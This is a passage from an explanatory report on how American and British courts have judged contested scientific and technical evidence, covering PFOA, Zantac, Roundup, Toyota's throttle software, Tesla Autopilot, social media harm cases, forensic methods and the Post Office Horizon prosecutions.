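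Under a 2004 settlement, DuPont and the residents chose three epidemiologists, none of whom had worked for either side, to form the C8 Science Panel. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a link was more likely than not among the residents. Both sides agreed in advance to accept the panel's findings. DuPont would not dispute general causation for any disease the panel linked to PFOA, and the residents would give up their injury claims for any disease it did not link.

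The residents' lawyers used $70 million of the settlement to gather data. They paid people $400 each to answer a health questionnaire and give blood, and about 69,000 did so within roughly a year. For its cancer study, the panel estimated the past exposure of more than 32,000 residents and workers and checked their diagnoses against medical records. By 2012 it had examined dozens of diseases and found probable links to six: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy.

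About 3,500 people with these diseases then sued. In the first trial, in 2015, a jury awarded $1.6 million to Carla Bartlett, who had developed kidney cancer. DuPont lost two more trials, and in 2017 it and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle the rest.

Bartlett might well have lost under the doubling rule. In the panel's data, even the most exposed quarter of people had about 1.6 times the kidney cancer risk of the least exposed quarter, so PFOA would account for a little over a third of the cases in the most exposed group. She won because DuPont had given up arguing that PFOA could not cause her disease, and the evidence about her in particular persuaded the jury.

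Later reviews support the panel's findings to different degrees. In 2022, the National Academies reviewed PFOA and related chemicals and found sufficient evidence of an association with kidney cancer and high cholesterol, but only limited evidence for the other four conditions. In 2023, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified PFOA as a cause of cancer in humans, based mainly on animal experiments and evidence of how the chemical acts in cells.

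This is the most impressive contribution a court case has made to the science of a chemical, but no court could have ordered it. DuPont had to agree, and it probably expected the panel to find nothing. Conditions were also unusually good for research. Tens of thousands of people had drunk from a few known water supplies, and PFOA stays in the blood for years, so researchers could still measure it long afterward.

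### Zantac

Juries differed over the same evidence about Bendectin, and judges differed in the litigation over Zantac, a heartburn drug whose active ingredient is ranitidine. In 2019, the online pharmacy Valisure reported finding more than 3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, in a single tablet. The FDA's limit was 96 nanograms a day. But Valisure had heated the drug to 266 degrees Fahrenheit, and its equipment produced NDMA in the process. At body temperature, Valisure found none unless it added a nearly lethal amount of salt. The FDA's own tests found much smaller amounts, though some pills exceeded the limit, and the manufacturers withdrew the drug.

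The federal courts grouped their Zantac (ranitidine) cases before Judge Rosenberg in Florida. In December 2022, in *In re Zantac*, Rosenberg excluded the claimants' causation experts and gave judgment for the manufacturers. The experts had inferred ranitidine's effects from studies of people exposed to NDMA by eating processed meat or inhaling fumes in rubber factories. By then, ten groups of researchers had studied people who took ranitidine, and no scientist outside the lawsuits had published a conclusion that it caused cancer.

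Meanwhile, nearly 75,000 people had sued in Delaware. Almost 90% of them had a type of cancer that the claimants' lawyers in the federal case had stopped pursuing for lack of evidence. The Delaware claimants presented new experts, who also relied on NDMA studies. In May 2024 a Delaware trial judge let all of these experts testify, leaving the jury to weigh the objections to their testimony. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that judges in California and Illinois had admitted similar testimony.

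The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2025. In the Delaware *In re Zantac*, Justice LeGrow (2025) wrote for the court that an expert could use studies of NDMA only with a reliable way of connecting them to ranitidine, such as showing that the doses were comparable. In a later *In re Zantac* ruling from April 2026, Jones (2026) dismissed every case filed in Delaware by December 2025. He refused to let the claimants improve their experts' reports because they had seen Rosenberg's criticisms and gone ahead anyway.

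For a little over thirteen months, then, juries in Delaware could hear the same kind of expert evidence that a federal court had excluded. In those months GSK, one of the manufacturers, settled most of its Zantac cases. GSK said there was "no consistent or reliable evidence" that the drug increased the risk of any cancer (Fortune, 2024). The settlement led to a charge of £1.8 billion in 2024, according to GSK's *Annual Report 2025*. Some of that presumably went to cases in other states, but tens of thousands of the cases were in Delaware, and a year later they would have been worth very little.

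The science seems to favour GSK. In 2023, Seng Chan You and colleagues compared ranitidine with similar heartburn drugs in records of about 1.2 million patients and found no meaningful difference in cancer rates. The first Zantac jury, in Chicago in May 2024, also rejected the plaintiff's claim. A jury may therefore still reach a sound verdict when a judge admits weak expert testimony.

The law remains unsettled. The federal claimants have appealed, and Courthouse News' *11th Circuit open to reviving class action over heartburn drug* reports their argument that Rosenberg weighed the science herself when she should only have judged its reliability. The appeal was still undecided when Jones ruled. Two decisions in July 2026 point in opposite directions. The Second Circuit revived the acetaminophen cases in *Rutledge*, and two weeks later the Eleventh Circuit (2026), which will decide the Zantac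 appeal, upheld the exclusion of two causation experts in a case about toxic exposure from a Lockheed Martin site.

### Roundup

It is harder to say who was right about Roundup, the weedkiller made by Monsanto. The US Environmental Protection Agency has concluded repeatedly since 1991 that its main ingredient, glyphosate, is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Some of these differences are not real disagreements, because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators assess whether it is likely to at the levels people encounter.

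The human studies are mixed. In 2018, researchers who had followed more than 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer in most of the lawsuits. A year later, Luoping Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with five others, focusing on the most heavily exposed people, and estimated a relative risk of 1.41. Even if that figure is right, glyphosate would account for only about 29% of lymphomas in the heavily exposed group.

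Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in charge of the Roundup cases, thought the evidence was too equivocal for a firm conclusion but let some of the experts testify. The first three juries, all in California, found against Monsanto. One awarded more than $2 billion to a couple, but the trial judge cut the award to $87 million. Monsanto has since won more trials than it has lost, but by 2020 its owner, Bayer, had agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle most of the claims. Jurors may have been punishing Monsanto for its conduct, since internal emails suggested that its staff had secretly helped write research in its favour.

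In 2025, a journal retracted a widely cited review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because documents from the lawsuits indicated that Monsanto employees had contributed to it without credit. In 2022, an appeal court had set aside the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate after finding that the agency had not followed its own guidelines on cancer. These events make the regulators' agreement somewhat weaker evidence than it seemed when the first juries rejected it, though neither shows that Roundup causes lymphoma.

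In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court took much of the question away from juries. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. In June, the Court held 7–2 that federal law preempts his claim. The EPA had approved the label without a warning. Manufacturers must use the label the EPA approves, and states may not add to it by statute or jury verdict.

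The Court ruled that the EPA decides what the label says about cancer, but it did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Michigan Public's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reports that experts had expected such a ruling to narrow the company's liability in tens of thousands of cases. Claims that do not depend on the label, such as a claim that Monsanto designed Roundup badly, may survive.

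### Famous cases are not a random sample

An error rate calculated from these cases would mean little, because they aren't a representative sample. People who think courts are bad at science made the Bendectin and breast implant cases famous, while people who think lawsuits protect the public prefer to cite PFOA, asbestos and tobacco. Cases in which the experts broadly agreed and the company paid a sensible amount get little attention.

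Lawyers also filter the cases before anyone writes about them. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides will usually settle when they can predict the result, which leaves the uncertain cases for trial. If so, courts will look erratic even if the law works well in most disputes, because most disputes never reach trial. Some mistakes leave no case to study. A company may drop a safe drug because its insurer is nervous, and a patient won't sue over a chemical if nobody has connected it to the disease.

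Only some of the remaining cases can be checked, because scientists need a reason and money to study a product after the trial, and large lawsuits often provide both. The sociologist of science Jasanoff observes in *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* that the parties generate much of the science that courts hear. Later scientific consensus is therefore most likely to exist for products that attracted thousands of claims.

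A better method is to have independent experts review ordinary claims. David Studdert and colleagues did this for medical malpractice in 2006, with 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Doctors read the files and judged whether an error had injured the patient. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found an injury caused by error, and in 28% of those where they found an injury but no error. That is a respectable record, with mistakes in both directions, and much less dramatic than the famous cases suggest. But those reviewers could compare a doctor's conduct with established practice. The early implant trials had no established answer to use for comparison, and no one has done a similar review for claims about new drugs or chemicals.

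## How have juries handled the design of cars, software and social media?

Jurors in a drug case mostly decide whether a product causes a disease. In a design case, they must also decide whether engineers should have built the product differently. Later research cannot settle that question the way it settled the safety of Bendectin, because the answer partly depends on how much cost and inconvenience people should accept for extra safety.

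### What makes a design defective

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test works for simple failures, since nobody needs an expert to know that a car's brakes should stop the car. But few people have any expectation about how throttle software should handle a memory error. In 1994, California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience.

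Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could have made at an acceptable cost. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Suppose a sensor would prevent four deaths in a million cars, and each life is valued at $10 million, so the sensor is worth $40 million. If it costs $20 per car, or $20 million in all, the design without it is defective. If it costs $50 per car, or $50 million in all, the design without it is acceptable, and a jury that applies the test correctly must award nothing to the families of the four people who died. Jurors seem to dislike this kind of reasoning. In a 2000 experiment, Kip Viscusi found that mock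 jurors tended to punish a car company more if it had done such a calculation before choosing its design.

A jury also sees only one of the many kinds of accident that engineers must design for. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police car slid sideways into a steel pole, which tore through the car's body and left the officer paralysed. A jury awarded about $2 million because a continuous steel frame would have kept the pole out. Chrysler argued that such a frame would have made the car heavier, more expensive and more dangerous in other crashes, since a flexible body absorbs some of the impact. The appeal court upheld the award but complained that another jury could hold Chrysler liable for making a frame too rigid. Ruth Calder's proposed confirmation step has a similar weakness, because users who have to confirm everything may stop reading what they confirm.

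### Toyota's throttle software

In 2002, Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its engine with electronics. Over the following years, thousands of drivers reported that their Toyotas had sped up on their own. The US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reports that engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars from owners who had complained. They found no way for the software to open the throttle wide by itself. Complaints had not risen across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle was introduced, though they did rise with publicity. NASA added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur." The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, left out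 this caution when he said that there was no electronic cause, "Period," as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA can't find unintended acceleration causes in Toyota's electronic throttle control system*.

*Bookout v. Toyota* came to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up as she left a highway in 2007, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The claimants' software expert was Michael Barr, whose team had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code in a secure room. The slides he showed the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several things NASA had not known. NASA believed the software kept spare copies of its critical throttle data so that it could detect corruption, but Barr found no spare copy of the number that set how far the throttle opened. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of an important block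 of memory, but Barr calculated 94%. NASA also never saw the code for a second chip that was supposed to catch the first one's errors.

Barr explained the crash by arguing that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the 24 small programs on the main chip. That program set the throttle and ran most of the safety checks, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open and those checks would not respond. When testers deliberately stopped it in a moving Camry with the cruise control set at 68 miles per hour, the car went past 90. Barr proposed having the second chip restart the main chip whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the cost at $0.00 per car, because the chip had room for the extra code.

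This was strong evidence that the design was bad, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erases the evidence. The 2005 Camry's data recorder also saved no data from before a crash. He therefore argued by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault and no sign of a trapped pedal, and the car had taken longer to stop than it should have with a closed throttle.

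Nobody could tell the jury how often this program stops in ordinary driving, and the tests could not show it because the testers had caused the failure themselves. The main rival explanation is that the driver pressed the wrong pedal, which is known to be a common mistake. When the regulator read the data recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, 35 showed no braking at all. Bookout's skid marks are some evidence that she was braking. But if software failures are extremely rare and pedal mistakes are not, ruling out floor mats and mechanical faults does not make software the likely cause.

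The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard," according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates vehicle safety. That finding allowed the jury to award punitive damages, but Toyota settled before sunrise the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013). Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota after a ten-week trial over another Camry crash. The two juries did not disagree about the software, because the lawyers in the Los Angeles case had blamed the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

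Because of the settlement, no appeal court reviewed Barr's evidence. Other engineers cannot fully check it either. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr doubts that anyone could find his 800-page report outside the court system. Even so, a lawsuit uncovered facts about the software that NASA had missed, because Barr had more time and could compare the code with Toyota's internal documents and its engineers' sworn testimony.

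### Tesla's Autopilot

Newer cars record far more than the 2005 Camry did, but the manufacturer may control the recordings. This mattered in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

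McGee was plainly at fault, so the dispute was about whether Tesla was too. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The claimants argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that kind of road and did too little to check that drivers were watching. They could point to a 2017 recommendation by federal crash investigators that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads, and to a better design that General Motors was already selling, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

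The claimants' lawyers also struggled to get the car's data. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but that Tesla later said it could not find the record. The claimants had to hire a specialist to recover the data from a chip in the wrecked car, and they used it to show the jury what the car had detected before the crash. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. If the chip had been destroyed, the jury would have known much less about what Autopilot did.

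The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. No expert can measure such a share, but it determines how much each party pays. Compensatory damages totaled about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Tesla alone owes another $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

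In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises the business lobby's objection that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. That fairly describes what the jury did, but the jury was not obviously wrong. If the law never required more than standard practice, an industry could keep a dangerous design by making sure every company used it.

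The punitive damages may be easier to attack. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. If it counts all of the compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages is already below the limit.

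Two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Each jury considered different facts and gave no reasons, so an engineer cannot learn from the three verdicts how closely a car has to monitor its driver.

### Social media

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was 6 and Instagram since she was 11. She had developed depression and become preoccupied with flaws in her appearance. The trial lasted more than a month and was a bellwether for about 2,000 other lawsuits, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Half the money was compensation and half was punitive damages, and Meta was to pay 70% of each.

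Her lawyers had to build their case around design because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. They blamed endless scrolling, automatic playback, constant notifications and beauty filters. This also made it easy to suggest a safer alternative, since the companies could have left out each feature. The jury found the companies negligent, meaning that they had been careless in designing their apps and warning users about them.

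Causation was harder to prove. Meta and Google said no scientific evidence showed that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to medical records of abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But the jury only had to find that the apps were a "substantial factor," not the main cause. Depression comes in degrees, so jurors could believe that Kaley would have been unhappy anyway and still conclude that the apps made her worse. The doubling rule from the drug cases is of little use for such an injury, because it treats an illness as something a person either has or does not have.

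The wider research was inconclusive. In 2023, a committee of the National Academies found that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but it identified ways the apps could harm some of them. In an experiment before the 2018 American elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing improved slightly. A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few heavy users, but a jury cannot infer from it whether Kaley was one of them.

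Internal documents helped her lawyers more. Meta wrote in one that to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram required users to be at least 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew children were using its product and wanted them to, but poor evidence that the product made anyone ill.

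Some of Meta's own research bears on causation. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings about a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filings alleged that Meta had stopped the research and withheld the results, while Meta said the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook and rated their own moods, so the result could partly reflect what they expected to feel. But the public would probably not have heard of the study without the lawsuits.

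Jurors may also have been reacting to the companies' conduct. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one who said, "We wanted them to feel it." That wish is a legitimate reason to award punitive damages, but it should not influence the jury's decision about causation, and nobody outside the jury can tell whether it did.

Meta still says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app," and Google says that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused them a new trial. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform." Meta replied that this theory is a way around Section 230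 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Both companies appealed in July. If they win on Section 230 or the First Amendment, the appeal court may not have to decide whether the apps harmed her.

The distinction between design and content is also less clear than Kuhl's ruling implies. Endless scrolling keeps a child awake only if the content holds the child's attention. Because the design's effect depends on the content, an appeal court could reasonably disagree with her.

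The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how well it protected young users from sexual predators. The state had to prove only that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, not that Instagram had made a particular child ill. In August, a judgment in a related New Mexico case came to nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

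Claims by individuals have been less predictable. The second Los Angeles claimant, a Florida minor, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap. He then dropped his claim against Meta days before jury selection and received nothing from the company, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*. Jury selection in another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

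### What Meta's settlement proves

On August 18, 2026, four states took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay them at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. The guaranteed amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives as $201 billion.

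Meta also has to change its products. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. Facebook and Instagram will limit them to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise. The apps will silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Meta must also get better at detecting users' ages and give an independent auditor access to its data.

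A judge entered Meta's commitments as a court order on the day of the announcement, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), so the states can go back to court if Meta breaks them. But messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour daily limit. A Stanford researcher points out in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that endless scrolling, one of the features that Kaley's lawyers blamed, remains.

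The settlement provides very little evidence about whether Instagram harms teenagers, and the breast implant settlement was no better as evidence of harm. Meta admitted nothing, and the agreement bars other claimants from using it as evidence of liability. The states had sued mainly over deception and the collection of children's data, so a verdict might not have answered the question either. Both sides compromise in a settlement, as Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. A company that thinks it has a one in five chance of losing $100 billion would be sensible to pay $12 billion, even if it is sure that its product is safe.

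The amount does show that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, and the product changes could help teenagers even if nobody proves the original claim. But nobody has established that a two-hour limit is better for them than a one-hour limit or none, because the figure came from negotiation rather than an experiment.

Meta's new rules could provide the missing evidence. The company will change the same features for millions of teenagers within months, and it must give the auditor data on how its mandatory pauses affect the heaviest users. Researchers could learn a lot from this, but the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Meta's settlement also has no equivalent of the science panel in the PFOA case, and the spending PPC Land lists covers areas such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and public education.

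Individuals and school districts are still pursuing their claims, and they still have to prove causation themselves. All four companies settled the first school district case in May, before it reached a jury. The next one, from Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026).

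## Why did criminal courts accept unreliable forensic evidence for so long?

In most of the civil cases described so far, both sides could pay for experts. Criminal defendants usually cannot, so the prosecution's forensic evidence often goes unchallenged. Until the late 1980s, the examiners who compared hairs, bite marks and bullets also had no independent way to learn when they were wrong. DNA testing gave them one, because laboratories could retest evidence that the police had kept from old cases. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 people convicted in American courts.

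### What the audits found

*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009) examined the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA later cleared. In 82 of the trials (60%), a forensic analyst for the prosecution drew conclusions that the data did not support. Seventy-two analysts from 25 states gave such testimony, so the problem went well beyond a few individuals.

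One of the 137 was Gary Dotson, whom an Illinois jury convicted of rape in 1979. An analyst testified that the semen came from someone with type B blood, which Dotson shared with 11% of white people. The analyst did not mention that the victim had type B blood too. Her own fluids could have hidden the man's type, so the test had ruled out nobody. The analyst's laboratory work was sound, but he misled the jury about what it meant.

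Everyone in this sample was innocent, so the 60% figure cannot show how common invalid testimony is in ordinary trials. Neufeld also co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. The FBI's review of its own hair examiners is better evidence, because the FBI did not select cases by innocence and had no reason to exaggerate its mistakes. It covered cases from before 2000 in which an examiner had linked a defendant to a crime by comparing hairs under a microscope. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that, as of April 2015, the review had found erroneous statements by examiners in 257 of 268 trials, including 33 of the 35 in which the defendant was sentenced to death.

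According to Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017), some examiners had told juries that a hair could have come from only one person. Others had attached probabilities to a match. Neither claim had a scientific basis. The FBI had no written standards for what hair examiners could say in court until 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The review does not show that the 257 defendants were innocent, because the other evidence against many of them may have been strong.

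In 2009, the National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* concluded that DNA analysis was the only forensic method that had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) asked whether anyone had tested each method on samples whose true source was known. The table gives PCAST's best estimates of how often examiners matched samples that came from different sources.

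| Method | PCAST's conclusion | False matches in tests |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Extremely rare, apart from human error |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but less accurate than many jurors expect | 1 in 604 in one study, 1 in 24 in another |
| Firearms | Not yet established | 1 in 66 in the only suitable study |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | Typically more than 1 in 10 |
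| Shoeprints, linked to one particular shoe | Not valid | No suitable studies |

The firearms error rate depends on how one counts inconclusive answers. In that study, 218 examiners compared 2,178 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns. They wrongly matched 22 pairs, correctly separated 1,421, and called the other 735 inconclusive. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which gives 22 errors in 1,443, or 1 in 66. Counting them as acceptable lowers the rate to 1 in 99. Counting them as mistakes, because the guns really were different, raises it to about 1 in 3.

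### How forensic scientists and prosecutors replied

The replies to the PCAST report, collected in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018), were mostly hostile. The FBI said the report had ignored many published studies. Crime laboratory directors thought its definition of a good study was arbitrary and wanted practitioners to help design the tests. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic, and argued that forensic methods are partly technical skills that need not meet scientific standards.

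PCAST (2017) responded in an addendum that it had asked for any suitable studies it had missed, and that the Justice Department eventually said it had none to add. People acquire real skills that they cannot fully explain, so the prosecutors' argument has some force. But people learn from experience only if they find out when they are wrong, which firearms examiners almost never do.

A more persuasive objection is that most of the wrongful convictions have several causes, according to a National Institute of Justice publication, so how much to blame forensic science is partly a matter of interpretation. Dotson's accuser later admitted that she had invented the rape, and a more careful analyst might not have prevented his conviction.

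### How a bad method becomes settled law

Bite-mark evidence shows how courts came to accept unreliable forensic methods. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court allowed testimony from three dentists linking the defendant's teeth to a wound on a murdered woman's nose. The dentists conceded that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites, but said this mark was exceptionally clear. The court reasoned that jurors could compare the photographs and casts for themselves.

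Other courts then cited *Marx* as if it had shown that bite-mark comparison was reliable in general. Courts follow precedent so that they treat similar cases alike, which makes sense for questions of law but much less for questions of fact, such as how often dentists are wrong. Fifty decisions that all rely on *Marx* contain no more evidence about dentists' error rate than *Marx* did. Yet after fifty such decisions, a judge who excluded bite marks would seem to be taking a greater risk than one who admitted them.

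Even judges who noticed that research was missing could find reasons not to require it. In 2003, the Fourth Circuit said that more research on fingerprints would be welcome, but that keeping fingerprint evidence out of court until it was done would "make the best the enemy of the good."

Defendants could rarely challenge this evidence. Defence experts testified in only 19 of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld reviewed, and most states did not routinely pay for them. One expert received $100 to review the evidence against Gerald Davis in West Virginia. He correctly testified that the semen could not have come from Davis, but the jury convicted Davis anyway.

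Examiners often claimed to be almost infallible. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, recounts a 2008 exchange in which Judge Jed Rakoff of New York asked a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero. When Rakoff asked how that could be, the examiner replied that in every case in which he had testified, "the guy's been convicted." This reasoning is circular, because the juries may well have convicted on the strength of his testimony. In a ruling that year, Rakoff allowed a firearms examiner to say only that a match was more likely than not.

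Jurors have little reason to doubt such claims. In a study Koehler reports, people's median estimates of the error rates of five forensic methods ranged from 1 in 100,000 for comparing documents to 1 in 10 million for DNA. Fingerprints were among the five, and even the lower fingerprint error rate in PCAST's table is more than 150 times the highest of those estimates. Brandon Garrett and colleagues later surveyed 164 judges, who were more realistic than lay people but still tended to underestimate the error rates.

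Appeals left many of these mistakes uncorrected. Appeal courts defer to trial judges' decisions about experts in criminal cases too, and they often uphold a conviction despite bad evidence if they think the rest of the case was strong enough. The Supreme Court of Mississippi twice rejected Kennedy Brewer's challenges to bite-mark testimony by the dentist Michael West. DNA later pointed to another man, who confessed.

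The British case of Sally Clark went wrong in a similar way. In 1999, a jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician put the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, which is valid only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. The figure was also not the chance that Clark was innocent, because mothers who murder two babies are extremely rare too. In 2000, the Court of Appeal recognised problems with the statistic but upheld the convictions because it found the other evidence overwhelming. Clark went free in 2003, after her supporters discovered that a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed test results pointing to an infection. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case "could still occur"* that experts think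 such a miscarriage could still happen.

The early history of DNA evidence suggests that judges could have encouraged better forensic methods by excluding unreliable results. Laboratories in the 1980s had no consistent rules for deciding whether two DNA samples matched. In 1989, a New York judge refused to let prosecutors use a claimed match, and scientists then worked together to develop reliable methods. Judges kept admitting hair and bite-mark comparisons, so examiners in those fields had much less reason to test their methods.

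### What has changed since 2016

Reform has been slow. In 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the national commission on forensic science expire. Skene explains that judges have been more willing to limit examiners' testimony than to exclude it. For instance, a judge may let a firearms examiner describe similarities between two cartridge cases but not say how likely it is that they came from the same gun. Jurors may not notice the difference. In its note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702, the committee also tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

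A few courts have gone further. In 2023, Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that an examiner should not have testified that bullets came from a particular gun. In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals held that the state had not shown that the standard method of matching cartridge cases is scientifically valid. The court objected that the method depends on each examiner's own unstated criteria.

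Bite-mark analysis has fared worse. In 2023, NIST, the government's standards institute, found that the method lacks a sufficient scientific foundation. In April 2025, a Louisiana judge threw out the murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, who had been on death row since 1998. Michael West, the dentist in Brewer's case, had examined the child whom Duncan was accused of killing, and a video showed him pressing a mould of Duncan's teeth into her skin. Louisiana's courts took 27 years to reject that evidence, and Duncan could have been executed in that time.

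### The Post Office and its software

The closest precedent for a dispute about AI involves accounting software. In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall that Horizon showed. It could sue them or, because English law allows private prosecutions, prosecute them itself. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts used evidence from Horizon to convict more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convicted in the previous eleven years.

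The law had just made such prosecutions easier. Section 69 of a 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule. The Post Office had also argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. From 2000, courts instead presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not. The presumption originally applied to mechanical instruments, and IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Law Commission meant it to cover computers as well.

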